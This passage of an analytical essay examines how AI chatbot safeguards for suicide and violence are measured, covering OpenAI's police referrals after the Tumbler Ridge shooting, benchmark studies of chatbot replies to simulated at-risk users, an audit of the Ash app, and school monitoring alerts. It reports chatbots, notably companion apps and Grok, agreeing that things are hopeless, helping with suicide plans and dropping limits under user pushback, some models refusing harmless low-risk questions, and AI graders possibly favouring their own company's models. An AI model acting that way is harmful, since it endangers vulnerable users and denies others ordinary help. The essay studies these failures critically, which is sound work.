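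The farmer's lawyer denies that the farmer is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The complaint seems fair, because a violent sentence could be a plan that the user brought to the chatbot or his next line in a story it was helping him write, and investigators need both sides of the conversation to tell which. The families in Tumbler Ridge also want to see ChatGPT's replies, in their case because the replies might show that it encouraged an attacker.

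### What the 2027 safety report would need to contain

The first edition of OpenAI's Community Safety Report will cover July to December 2026, and the company plans to publish a new one every six months. According to Rijo, it will explain how the company detects and responds to violence and will include anonymised examples and "relevant data". OpenAI has not committed to publishing any particular figures. Like news coverage, a report that relied on selected examples would not show how typical those cases were, and OpenAI would be the one selecting them.

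The simplest useful addition would be to publish how many accounts the classifiers flagged, how many received human review, how many went to in-depth investigation, and how many OpenAI banned or referred. OpenAI should break the referrals down by country and type of threat, and give the same figures for earlier periods. It already publishes comparable figures for the requests it receives. In the first half of 2026, it received 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations and 28 emergency requests.

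The report would also need to record whether, after each referral, the police found a weapon or other preparations, arrested someone, arranged mental-health care, found no danger, or never replied. These categories are imperfect, because an arrest doesn't prove that there was a plot, as the Brazilian case shows, and a visit that ends without an arrest may still have prevented harm. But the public could draw some conclusions from knowing whether police found no danger in 190 cases out of 200 or in only ten. OpenAI would have to ask police forces for this information and disclose how often it got none.

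Misses are harder to count. Whenever police name the perpetrator of a serious attack, OpenAI could search for an account, as it did after Tumbler Ridge, and report how many of these people had discussed violence with ChatGPT and how many of those it had referred to police. The share referred would make the safeguard look worse than it is, because the list of attackers would leave out anyone a referral had stopped. OpenAI should therefore publish that share alongside the number of referrals that police judged credible.

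Finally, outside experts who don't know the outcomes could reread a random sample of referred and unreferred cases under both the old and new criteria. This would show how many more people the looser criteria affect and how often OpenAI's reviewers disagree with independent ones. It would also help show how unusual Van Rootselaar's account looked in June 2025 compared with the others OpenAI's reviewers saw, which can't be learned from the lawsuits.

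### Privacy and the families' reply

Critics of referrals worry partly about who decides. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), governments need valid legal process to get a user's data unless OpenAI believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. ConductAtlas' *Data Sharing with Law Enforcement and Government Authorities*, a commentary on OpenAI's privacy policy, objects that this good-faith standard gives the company wide discretion to disclose conversations without a court order, and that it does not guarantee that users are notified. The problem grows as the criteria extend beyond plain emergencies, such as a user naming a school and a date, to cases that may not be emergencies, such as a user writing violent fantasies for a week.

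Calling the police can also harm users. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that needless police involvement can cause. If people learn that sharing dark thoughts can bring officers to their homes, some will stop sharing them, including people whom a good reply might have calmed. Osano's privacy newsletter, *building the plane while flying it*, asks whether AI can do the work of a mandated reporter accurately and privately. Mandated reporters are people, such as teachers and doctors, who must by law report certain dangers. Unlike a teacher, who usually knows the child, an OpenAI reviewer knows only the user's account.

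In reply, the families' lawyer, Jay Edelson, contrasted Van Rootselaar's conversations with someone asking Google where to buy a gun, as Claims Journal (2026) reported. In their April lawsuits, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge*, the families call the attack an "entirely foreseeable result of deliberate design choices". With 900 million users, it was certainly foreseeable that *somebody* who talked to ChatGPT about violence would commit it. Foreseeing that this user would do so was harder, and how much harder again depends on how many similar accounts there were. But the families have a strong point about design. If ChatGPT went along with fantasies of mass killing, OpenAI could have changed that without reporting anybody to the police or exposing private conversations.

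Canadian ministers have mostly asked for rules. They were disappointed when OpenAI's representatives brought no new safety measures to a meeting in February, according to press reports collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1375*. The Government of British Columbia wants national standards with clear reporting thresholds for all AI companies. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that only the people who make money from these safety systems are looking at them.

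A legal threshold would at least take the decision away from a company that might be embarrassed by its own reports. But if the law punished companies for failing to refer a user and never for a wrong referral, they would move towards the bottom row of the table above, and harmless users would suffer. Legislators could reduce that pressure by protecting companies that follow a published standard in good faith, and by requiring them to report their false alarms as well as their successes.

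Solomon has said that Canada's AI safety institute now has access to all of OpenAI's protocols and is writing a report. The institute can use the protocols to judge whether the rule for calling the police is sensible, but it would also need to read the conversations, including those of people who never hurt anyone, to judge how well OpenAI applies the rule.

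## Tests of chatbots on written prompts and in live conversations

Researchers outside the AI companies can rarely read what a chatbot wrote to a user in danger. To test how well it responds, they usually write the user's messages themselves, or have another AI model write them, and then grade the replies. The companies can also measure failures in real users' conversations. The two methods can give very different failure rates for the same chatbot, and people can easily quote one rate as if it were the other.

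### Simulated teenagers

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations with simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, each with an opening message, facts the teenager might reveal later and a description of a safe reply. An AI model then played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. At certain points the researchers split the conversation into different versions, so the teenager might agree to tell a parent in one and refuse in another. This produced 983 versions of the scenarios.

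Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, graded the transcripts on 22 criteria, such as whether the chatbot responded to indirect signs of suicide risk and avoided giving a diagnosis. The researchers ran the scenarios once with no added instructions and once with a system prompt that contained the user's age range and instructions to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people and avoid emotional dependence.

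The prompt cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, and all 18 chatbots did better with it. The failure rate fell from 54% to 15% for emotional dependence and from 56% to 22% for help with substance misuse. But it stayed at 52% in cases involving indirect suicide risk and close to 75% in cases involving self-harm.

A likely explanation is that the prompt named several things to avoid, and a model can avoid a named thing fairly easily. Working out that a vague remark may be about suicide is harder, and an instruction to put safety first does little to help. Some of the chatbots save their reasoning from before each reply, and it gives this explanation some support. In 30% of opening turns, the reasoning mentioned a worrying detail without treating it as a risk. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning missed the risk, 58% when it noticed the risk but did not plan every step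 the criterion required, and 14% when it planned them all. An AI model did this labelling too, and the risks that chatbots notice may be the easier ones.

The 52% failure rate comes from a scoring rule under which a chatbot fails a criterion in a scenario if it fails in *any* version of that scenario, so each extra version adds a chance to fail. The rate is therefore not the chance that a teenager who hints at suicide will get a bad reply. When Mock and colleagues compared teenagers who accepted help with teenagers who declined it, the failure rates without the prompt were 19.9% and 23.7%, about half of 52%, probably because each version counted separately. A failure can also be fairly mild, such as not asking a follow-up question that a clinician would have asked.

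The researchers also connected to the models directly, as software developers do, instead of through the apps. A real teenager on ChatGPT might also have seen a crisis message, or a parent might have received an alert. The 52% therefore describes only one of the safeguard's several layers.

The more useful results come from comparing copies of the same conversation, which are identical up to the point where they split, so the difficulty of the scenario cancels out. When the teenager pushed back against a chatbot's refusal, failures over mental health diagnosis rose by 11.8 percentage points without the prompt and by 9.9 with it. When the teenager declined outside help, failures over emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the prompt but only 1.6 with it. Even if the simulated teenagers are unrealistic in other ways, these differences are decent evidence that chatbots break some limits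 more often under pressure and that a prompt can reinforce some of those limits.

Ten clinicians graded 30 of the conversations, and Claude's grades matched the clinicians' majority in 91% of the judgements where there was one. Most of those judgements were about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 about the quality of the reply, agreement was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is high enough to separate the chatbots with the lowest and highest failure rates without the prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol at 14% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62%, but too low to rank chatbots a few percentage points apart.

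### Companion apps and general chatbots

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) tested and compared the apps themselves. The researchers work at a Singaporean government agency and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They invented six users, ranging from teenagers to an elderly widow, and portrayed each at two stages, thinking about suicide and planning it. An AI model played these users in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model, GPT-5.4, marked every harmful behaviour in the apps' replies, such as agreeing that things were hopeless, taking the place of professional care or helping with a suicide plan.

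| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Each row covers 120 conversations, so chance cannot explain the gap between the top and the bottom of the table. But the failure rates depend heavily on the threshold. If a single harmful behaviour counts as a failure, Claude's rate rises from 10% to 46.7% and GPT-5.5's from 16.7% to 48.3%. A journalist could truthfully report either that Claude handled nine in ten conversations without sustained harm or that it did something harmful in nearly half.

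Grok fully recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations and still behaved harmfully at least five times in most of them. A test that measured only whether chatbots notice danger would have rated it highly. The companion apps often responded warmly and without judgement, but they gave crisis referrals in only 5.4% of cases where users were thinking about suicide, compared with 82.9% for the general chatbots.

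The products also differed in how they responded when the simulated users moved from thinking about suicide to planning it. GPT-5.5's rate, as defined in the table, fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. GPT-5.5 apparently does better when the danger is obvious, which fits the poor results on indirect risk in *SAFE-Teen*. Liao and colleagues add that the AI judge may simply be more sensitive to explicit material.

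The weakest part of this study is its judge, GPT-5.4. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but the validation did not cover how accurately GPT-5.4 applied them to the transcripts. GPT-5.4 also graded GPT-5.5, a newer model from the same company. Bias towards that model could perhaps explain the difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between the general chatbots and Character.AI, especially as a competitor's model got the best score.

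### Why a hard test exaggerates ordinary failure

*Between Help and Harm*, a 2026 study in *JMIR Mental Health* by Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, used messages that were mostly less dramatic. The researchers drew 2,046 at random from 12 public datasets, which included counselling transcripts, forum posts and invented conversations. An AI model labelled 60% of them as showing no crisis. Five chatbot models answered each message three times, and an AI judge scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

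The share of harmful replies ranged from 0.26% for OpenAI's gpt-5-nano to 2.79% for grok-4-fast. On messages about self-harm alone, grok-4-fast's rate was 17.5%. Its overall rate includes many messages that gave the model little opportunity to do harm, so a researcher who had tested only self-harm messages would have reported a rate about six times as high.

Even among tests on the same topic, a model's failure rate depends on the prompts. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran several models through four existing tests. On a set of prompts about suicide and self-harm from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, GPT-5.1 gave potentially harmful replies 44% of the time. On two of the other tests, it made almost no mistakes.

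Test designers have good reason to choose hard prompts, because a test on which every model scores 99% can't show which model is better or whether a new version has improved. OpenAI tests its models on difficult conversations for this reason. The failure rate then depends largely on how hard the designer makes the prompts.

To convert a test score into a live failure rate, we would need to know how common such hard conversations are:

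*live failure rate = (share of hard conversations × failure rate on them) + (share of ordinary conversations × failure rate on them)*

A chatbot might mishandle 9% of hard conversations about suicide and 0.1% of ordinary ones. Its live failure rate would be 0.19% if one conversation in a hundred were hard, and 4.6% if half were. The test measures only the 9%, not the failure rate in ordinary conversations or the share of conversations that are hard.

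In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and found this gap throughout the field. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate, and 68% relied on single exchanges. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm. A pass-or-fail test can penalize a chatbot equally for forgetting to mention a helpline and for encouraging a suicide. Yu and colleagues also point out that halving a model's toxicity score would not necessarily halve the harm to users, because nobody has established how the two are related.

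Their first remedy is to multiply a model's failure rate on a topic by how often the topic comes up in real use. On one benchmark, GPT-4o failed to refuse 18.9% of prompts about self-harm and 50% of prompts for sexual content. In a public collection of about a million real chatbot queries, 0.05% concerned self-harm and 5.9% concerned sexual content. The raw failure rates differ by less than a factor of three, but after the multiplication, failures over sexual content are about 300 times as common as failures over self-harm, which occur roughly once in 10,600 messages.

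Weighting failure rates by how common each topic is clearly improves on the raw scores, but it can still mislead. One bad reply about self-harm may matter more than 300 sexual ones, so Yu and colleagues propose multiplying by severity too. Their method also doesn't correct for how hard the prompts are. They suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in real use. That is sensible when a test leaves out whole kinds of danger, but if the designer has collected the conversations most likely to go wrong, the true rate could easily be lower than the score.

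Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues take the stricter view that even rare harmful replies are unacceptable, since a single one could be catastrophic, and that the worst replies therefore matter more than the average. Their results support the second claim. Llama 4 Scout had a higher average score than GPT-4o mini (4.72 against 4.55) but gave harmful replies more often (0.80% against 0.47%), although GPT-4o mini was also the judge and may have favoured itself. The first claim is harder to apply, because no chatbot with millions of users will reach zero harmful replies, and presumably no human helpline does either. A standard that every model fails does not distinguish a model that is harmful once in 385 replies from one that is harmful once in 36.

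Both *SAFE-Teen* and the *JMIR* study found that chatbots often handle indirect signs of danger badly. All five models in the *JMIR* study did so, especially when users asked for information without explaining why. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a similar result from November 2025, when Common Sense Media's testers found that chatbots responded well to explicit statements about suicide but missed "breadcrumbs" scattered across a longer conversation.

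Most of these tests do not measure how a chatbot's caution affects harmless users. One message in the *JMIR* study was a question about how to cause ringing in someone's ears. The AI labelled it as violent thoughts, and the judge gave one model's reply the lowest possible score. The person who wrote it may have wanted to hurt somebody, or may have been curious about tinnitus. A chatbot that treated every such question as a threat would score better on indirect danger but would annoy many harmless users. To measure that effect, a test needs ambiguous messages from people who are known to be fine.

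### What OpenAI found in its live traffic

Companies can avoid the problem of unrealistic prompts by measuring real conversations. OpenAI's most detailed figures on suicide risk still appear to be those from October 2025. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It also estimated that the rate of replies falling short of its own standards on suicide and self-harm had dropped by 65%.

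These figures depend on a detector that finds the relevant conversations. OpenAI says that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall (another word for sensitivity), but it did not publish the detector's precision or recall. Both matter because such conversations are so rare. If 0.15% of users really were planning suicide, a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.95% would flag 0.17% of all users. If its specificity slipped to 99.9%, it would flag 0.22%. The apparent number of people in danger would rise by about 30% even though the true number stayed the same. A company can correct for such errors if it has measured them, but outsiders can't check the correction.

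A more serious problem is that a detector and a chatbot may overlook the same people. Suppose 1,000 users are in danger and the detector finds 800 of them, mostly those who speak plainly. The chatbot mishandles 2% of these, or 16 people. Among the 200 whose hints the detector missed, it mishandles 20%, or 40 people. The company would measure a failure rate of 2%, while the true rate is 5.6%. This kind of undercount probably happens, because chatbots did badly on indirect risk in the simulated conversations, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how large it is.

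The 65% is a relative reduction, and OpenAI did not give the rate before or after. A fall from 10% to 3.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% are both 65% reductions. If the final rates applied to the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week, 42,000 people would get a faulty reply in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

OpenAI published test results alongside the live figures, which allows a rare comparison between the two. The automated test for suicide and self-harm had more than 1,000 difficult conversations. The new version of GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's standards in 91% of them and the August version in 77%, so failures fell from 23% to 9%, or by 61%. The same calculation works for the other two areas that OpenAI measured:

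| Area | Failures on the hard test, before and after | Fall on the test | Estimated fall in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% → 3% | 94% | 80% |

For suicide and self-harm, the test and the live estimate agree well. In the other two areas, the test showed a larger improvement than OpenAI saw in real use. After the update, failures in the psychosis category fell to 35% of their former level in live conversations and to 11% on the test. A hard test can therefore overstate both how often a chatbot fails and how much it has improved.

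Clinicians saw even smaller improvements. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists compare the new model with an older one, GPT-4o, on difficult conversations. They found that the new model gave 52% fewer undesired replies about suicide and self-harm, 39% fewer about other mental health emergencies and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. These results are only loosely comparable with the automated ones, because the older model and perhaps the conversations were different. One reason for the gap may be that OpenAI used its detailed guides to good and bad replies both to teach the model and to track its performance, and a model can learn to follow a written guide faster than it learns to give replies that psychiatrists approve of.

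OpenAI also reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because the models were likely to fail in them. This is encouraging, since long conversations were the weakness OpenAI had admitted after Adam Raine's death. A figure for conversations as long as his would be more informative, because few test conversations resemble months of use at several hours a day.

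Saltz and Leibowicz compared the large developers' public policies as of February 2026 and found that nearly every developer had one on suicide and self-harm. The developers were less consistent in explaining clearly how they detect danger, respond to it and evaluate the results.

### Clinicians disagree about good replies

These failure rates all depend on people being able to tell good replies from bad ones. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether individual replies were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If about half the replies were desirable, random guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the clinicians were roughly halfway between guessing and perfect agreement.

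The *JMIR* study found similar disagreement. Two experts scored the same replies on the five-point scale. One scored higher than the other in 33% of cases and lower in 7%, and they rarely differed by more than one point. Experts also disagreed about which messages showed a crisis. When one labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another labelled it no crisis about half the time.

Some of this is carelessness or chance, but part of it reflects a dispute about what good care is. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 study by Santos and colleagues in which four mental health professionals listed what a chatbot should do in a crisis, including inviting the user to keep talking. Judd and colleagues then found that one open model became less likely to extend that invitation as the user showed more signs of suicide risk. A grader who wants chatbots to give a helpline number and step back would count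 this as a working safeguard, but by the professionals' list the model was abandoning people at the worst moment.

A compliance score of 91% therefore means that the model followed OpenAI's view of good care in 91% of hard conversations. Another panel of competent clinicians might have given 80% or 95%. This uncertainty matters a lot for any claim that a chatbot is safe enough, but less for comparing two versions of a model, provided the same people grade both without knowing which is which.

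Graders agree much more when the question is narrower. In Stamatis and colleagues' audit of real conversations, clinicians judged whether a conversation involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm and whether the chatbot had given crisis resources, and they agreed in 97% of cases. But this measure counts a helpline number as a success even if the rest of the reply is poor.

### Twenty thousand conversations with Ash

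The audit examined Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot for mental health support. Ash has two layers of protection. The chatbot itself is supposed to offer crisis resources when a user seems at risk, and a separate classifier reads the user's messages and can bring up a safety banner. A conversation counted as a failure only if both layers failed.

Stamatis and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 conversations each from September and December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. An AI judge read every conversation four times. The researchers set aside the flagged conversations that Ash's own classifier had also caught, and psychologists read the remaining flagged ones.

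| Stage of the audit | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the AI judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also caught by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 45 | 35 |
| User received no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The December numbers are lower partly because the researchers raised the threshold for sending a conversation to the psychologists. In September, one flag in four readings was enough. That produced more reading than they could keep up with, so in December it took three. None of the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags was a failure, so the December rule would have missed none of the failures found in September.

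In all, the classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, and the chatbot itself offered crisis resources in 77 of them, which is good evidence for having two layers that work differently. The other three all concerned self-harm without suicidal intent, so the audit found no suicide cases that both layers missed. In one, the user had written an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the conversation. In another, Ash got the user to commit to contacting a person but gave no helpline number. In the third, which a clinician might well call a success, Ash calmed the user down without mentioning any resources, and the user later wrote that the urge had gone away.

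Stamatis and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 0.38%, which is three failures among the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. But the 800 include 264 that psychologists found to be harmless. The paper's own definition of its main measure is the share of *confirmed* cases in which the user received no crisis resources, and this gives a different result. The same three failures can produce almost any impression:

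| Denominator | Number | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All sampled conversations | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Conversations flagged by the judge | 800 | 0.38% |
| At-risk conversations, estimated from a random sample | about 200 | 1.5% |
| At-risk conversations that the classifier missed | 80 | 3.75% |

The third row comes closest to the rate we want, the share of people at risk whom Ash failed, but it is also the least certain. For this estimate, clinicians did a further check, reading 600 randomly chosen conversations from the 20,000 without knowing what the judge or the classifier had decided. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, which suggests about 200 such conversations in the whole sample. Ash had given crisis resources in all six.

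From this check, the researchers calculate an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate by the rule of three (3 divided by 600). The bound applies to all conversations, but only 1% of them involved any risk, so a failure rate of 0.5% would mean that Ash failed half of the people at risk. Even if Ash failed 39% of at-risk users, it would still have a 5% chance of getting all six cases right. The random sample alone therefore rules out very little. The search through all 20,000 conversations is stronger evidence, though it depends on the AI judge having found nearly every real case. The judge found all six in the random sample, but with so few cases its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. Stamatis and colleagues calculate that there would then have been about five or six failures instead of three.

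Four of the six authors, including the lead author, work for Slingshot AI, so they had an interest in finding few failures. To their credit, they counted debatable cases as failures and kept the clinicians blind in the random sample. But the transcripts are private, for good reason, so nobody else can regrade them. The users had also opted in to research and may have trusted Ash more than other users did.

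The measure may favour Ash as well. Stamatis and colleagues warn that judging safety only by whether a reply contains a crisis helpline can be misleading, yet their audit comes close to doing this. On one of their written tests, Ash directly answered only about 5% of questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, such as requests for statistics, while the GPT-5 models answered all of them. Ash also gave fewer potentially harmful replies than its competitors on the campaign group's prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs (6.2%, against 18% to 52%). Some of that advantage may come from good clinical training and some from a general tendency to avoid answering, and Stamatis and colleagues admit that they cannot separate the two using their results.

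The study includes both written tests and live traffic, but it does not show how a test score translates into live failures, because the tests counted harmful content and the audit counted missing crisis resources. To find out, researchers would have to grade both kinds of conversation by the same criteria.

### Outside checks on company figures

In March 2026, people from AI companies, mental health organisations and universities attended a workshop at OpenAI's offices, for which Saltz and Leibowicz wrote their primer. They broadly agreed that it was not enough for companies to measure their own systems against their own rules. They wanted shared benchmarks, and many favoured a trusted third party that could store sensitive conversations and let researchers study them. The primer lists a 2026 auditing framework that has four levels of assurance and calls for deep access and continuous monitoring.

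Shared benchmarks would make it easier to compare companies, but they would not reveal how often safeguards fail in live conversations. The most valuable check on that would be an outside auditor who chooses which real conversations to read, including some that the company's detector did not flag. A purely random sample would be wasteful because it would contain few relevant cases. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning, a random sample of 10,000 users would include about 15 of them. The auditor could instead read many flagged conversations and a smaller share of the unflagged ones, then weight the results to correct for how likely each conversation was to be picked.

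Reading the unflagged part would be tedious but could completely change the audit's findings. If the auditor looked at 20,000 unflagged users and found two whom the chatbot had badly mishandled, that would suggest about 80,000 such cases among 800 million users, with a wide margin of error. A different AI model could do the first reading, as in the Ash audit, but clinicians would also have to read a random sample of what that model passed over.

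The graders should not know which model version wrote a reply or what happened to the user, and the company should publish how often the graders disagreed. It should also publish failure rates and the number of conversations they are based on, not just the percentage by which failures fell. The sample should include harmless conversations too, because otherwise a company could improve its figures by showing a helpline number to everyone who mentions feeling sad.

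To compare models over time, the auditor could keep a set of conversations that the company never sees and so can't train on, and use them to test each new model within the full product, including its classifiers and alerts. Grading this set and the live sample by the same criteria would show how well results on one predict results on the other.

Privacy is the main objection. Someone who confides in a chatbot has not agreed to let an auditor read the conversation. The Ash researchers removed identifying details and used only volunteers, which made their sample less representative. An auditor could also work inside the company's systems and take away only the counts. This would protect users better than handing over transcripts, but the public would have to trust the auditor. The company should therefore not be free to choose an auditor it likes, or to decide whether to publish the results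 after seeing them.

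## What happened after alerts in schools and on Facebook

An audit of conversations can show whether a safeguard flagged the right people, but not what happened to them after somebody acted on the flag. The best public records of these outcomes come from American schools, where software scans what students type and alerts staff. Facebook has run a similar system for its users since 2017 but has published much less about the results.

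### How schools monitor students

Gaggle, one of the best-known monitoring companies, scans the writing and searches of about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 school districts, as Bryan and Lurye reported in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (2025). It scans day and night, on school laptops and on school accounts that students open at home. When the algorithm finds possible signs of self-harm, violence or bullying, it sends a screenshot to a human reviewer. If the reviewer thinks the matter may be serious, Gaggle alerts the school, by telephone if the danger seems imminent. In rare cases where nobody answers, it may ask the police to visit the student for a welfare check.

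Other companies may skip human review. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies. Twelve said they monitored students around the clock wherever they were, but only six mentioned human reviewers. The study lists Gaggle among the companies without reviewers. Gaggle says it has them, so its website may simply not mention them. Students suing the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, allege that Gaggle outsources the reviewing to contractors, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

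GoGuardian, a competitor, began by matching keywords. This produced thousands of irrelevant alerts, so the company added AI in 2018, according to Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018). False alarms continued. Stateline's *Computer programs monitor students’ every word in the name of safety* (2024) describes how GoGuardian's system called a counsellor at a Delaware elementary school because a pupil, who was not suicidal, had searched for "how to die".

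### How many alerts were worth acting on

The clearest figures come from the Lawrence school district. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. Homework caused more than 200 of the false alarms. One student says Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Staff also called in photography students over suspected nudity, and the students showed from their own copies of the pictures that there was none.

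A precision of just over one-third is quite good for rare dangers, but it counts every alert that deserved some attention, not only those that involved a child about to die. Officials say Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Even if all of those came within the same ten months, they would probably be less than a tenth of the alerts. The algorithm alone may also have been wrong more than two-thirds of the time, because the district's figures leave out anything that Gaggle's reviewers had already dismissed.

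The officials' verdicts could be wrong too. If a suicidal student tells the principal that she was only joking, officials may record the alert as a non-issue.

Records from other districts contain less about what followed:

| District | Period | Alerts | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 | Almost two-thirds non-issues |
| Vancouver, Washington | October 2023 to October 2024 | Nearly 2,200 students flagged | One counsellor says parents hear at once in about half of cases |
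| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000, including 281 for suicide | None; officials do not track how well it works |
| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 | 72 involuntary hospitalisations |

In Vancouver, the system flagged about 10% of students overall and about a quarter of those at one arts school. The overall rate may not be too high, because about 20% of American high school students say they have seriously considered suicide, and a system that found all of them would have to flag more than 10% of students. Nobody has checked how many of the flagged students had considered suicide, and Vancouver's alerts also covered violence and other problems.

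Polk County has more than 100,000 students, so its 500 alerts come to about one a year for every 800 students. This rate is far lower than Vancouver's, and the way alerts were counted is a more likely reason than calmer students. The Polk County figure comes from the officers of the school safety programme, who may see only the alerts that somebody else has already judged serious. A count of alerts is hard to interpret unless the reader knows at which stage they were counted.

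Social Sentinel, a different kind of product that searched public social media posts for threats, has the worst record. Gulf Coast State College in Florida used it for two years without finding anything dangerous, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Colleges spend thousands on AI to prevent suicides and shootings*. One alert was about a fishing tournament with a spear gun among the prizes, and another was about a song lyric that mentioned shooting stars. This is good evidence about false alarms but poor evidence about misses, because a single college may have had no real threat to find in two years.

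### Students arrested, hospitalised and outed

In August 2023, classmates of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she answered with a joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. Her family says officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight without letting her speak to her parents. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

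Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as a "teachable moment". He has a point, since Gaggle did not make the arrest. But Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. A company that sells in several states knows that a safeguard that is fairly harmless in one can lead to a child's arrest in another.

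The 72 hospitalisations in Polk County took place under the Baker Act, a Florida law that lets the authorities have someone examined against their will if they seem dangerous to themselves or others. About one alert in seven led to a hospitalisation. This doesn't prove that those alerts were correct, because officials send a child for examination before a doctor has found out whether the danger is real. It would be more informative to know how many of the 72 the doctors kept in hospital. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, says that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic.

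An alert can also reveal something that the student wanted to keep private. In the Vancouver records, Bryan and Lurye found at least six students whom alerts had potentially outed to school officials as gay or transgender. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had outed a student to an unsupportive family. That alert may have been accurate about the self-harm, in which case it would count as a success in any table of true and false alarms, and the table would not show the harm from the outing.

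The reporters learned much of this by accident, when Vancouver answered their records request with links to screenshots that had no password. The links exposed almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. Gaggle now restricts access to screenshots after 72 hours. It leaves them open until then so that school staff who get an alert at night can read it on their phones.

### Children whom alerts may have helped

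School staff often believe that monitoring has saved lives, and some of their accounts are persuasive. In interviews for a 2023 report by RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, staff and health care providers described students at imminent risk of suicide whom the school's other programmes would not have detected, according to K-12 Dive. The Vancouver counsellor told Bryan and Lurye that families often don't know their child is struggling until an alert arrives. In a district near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking wrote messages on a monitored account, knowing that a staff member would read them.

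We should take these accounts seriously, because a counsellor who sits down with a flagged student can often tell that the student is in trouble. But she can't tell whether, without the alert, the student would have died or a friend or teacher would have noticed the next day. She also doesn't meet the students who stopped typing anything personal. Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, stopped searching for anything private on her school laptop, even questions about her period. The Vancouver counsellor who praised Gaggle for catching suicide and self-harm also said that students find a way round it once they know it flags them.

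The RAND researchers summarised their interviews in Time and said they had found no study that checked whether flagged students were at risk, or that looked for at-risk students the software had missed. In 2025, Bryan and Lurye found no independent evidence that monitoring lowers suicide or violence, and O'Daffer and colleagues reported that little research had examined whether it works.

The closest thing to a follow-up study is about MMGuardian, a phone app that parents buy. *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 parents, most of them within two days of an alert from the app. Before the alert, 32% had not known of any risk of suicide or self-harm. About three-quarters asked their child directly about suicidal thoughts, and about a third locked up dangerous items at home. Calling an ambulance or going to an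 emergency room was among the least common responses. Sixty-two percent thought the alert had improved their relationship with their child, but about a quarter thought their child now trusted them less.

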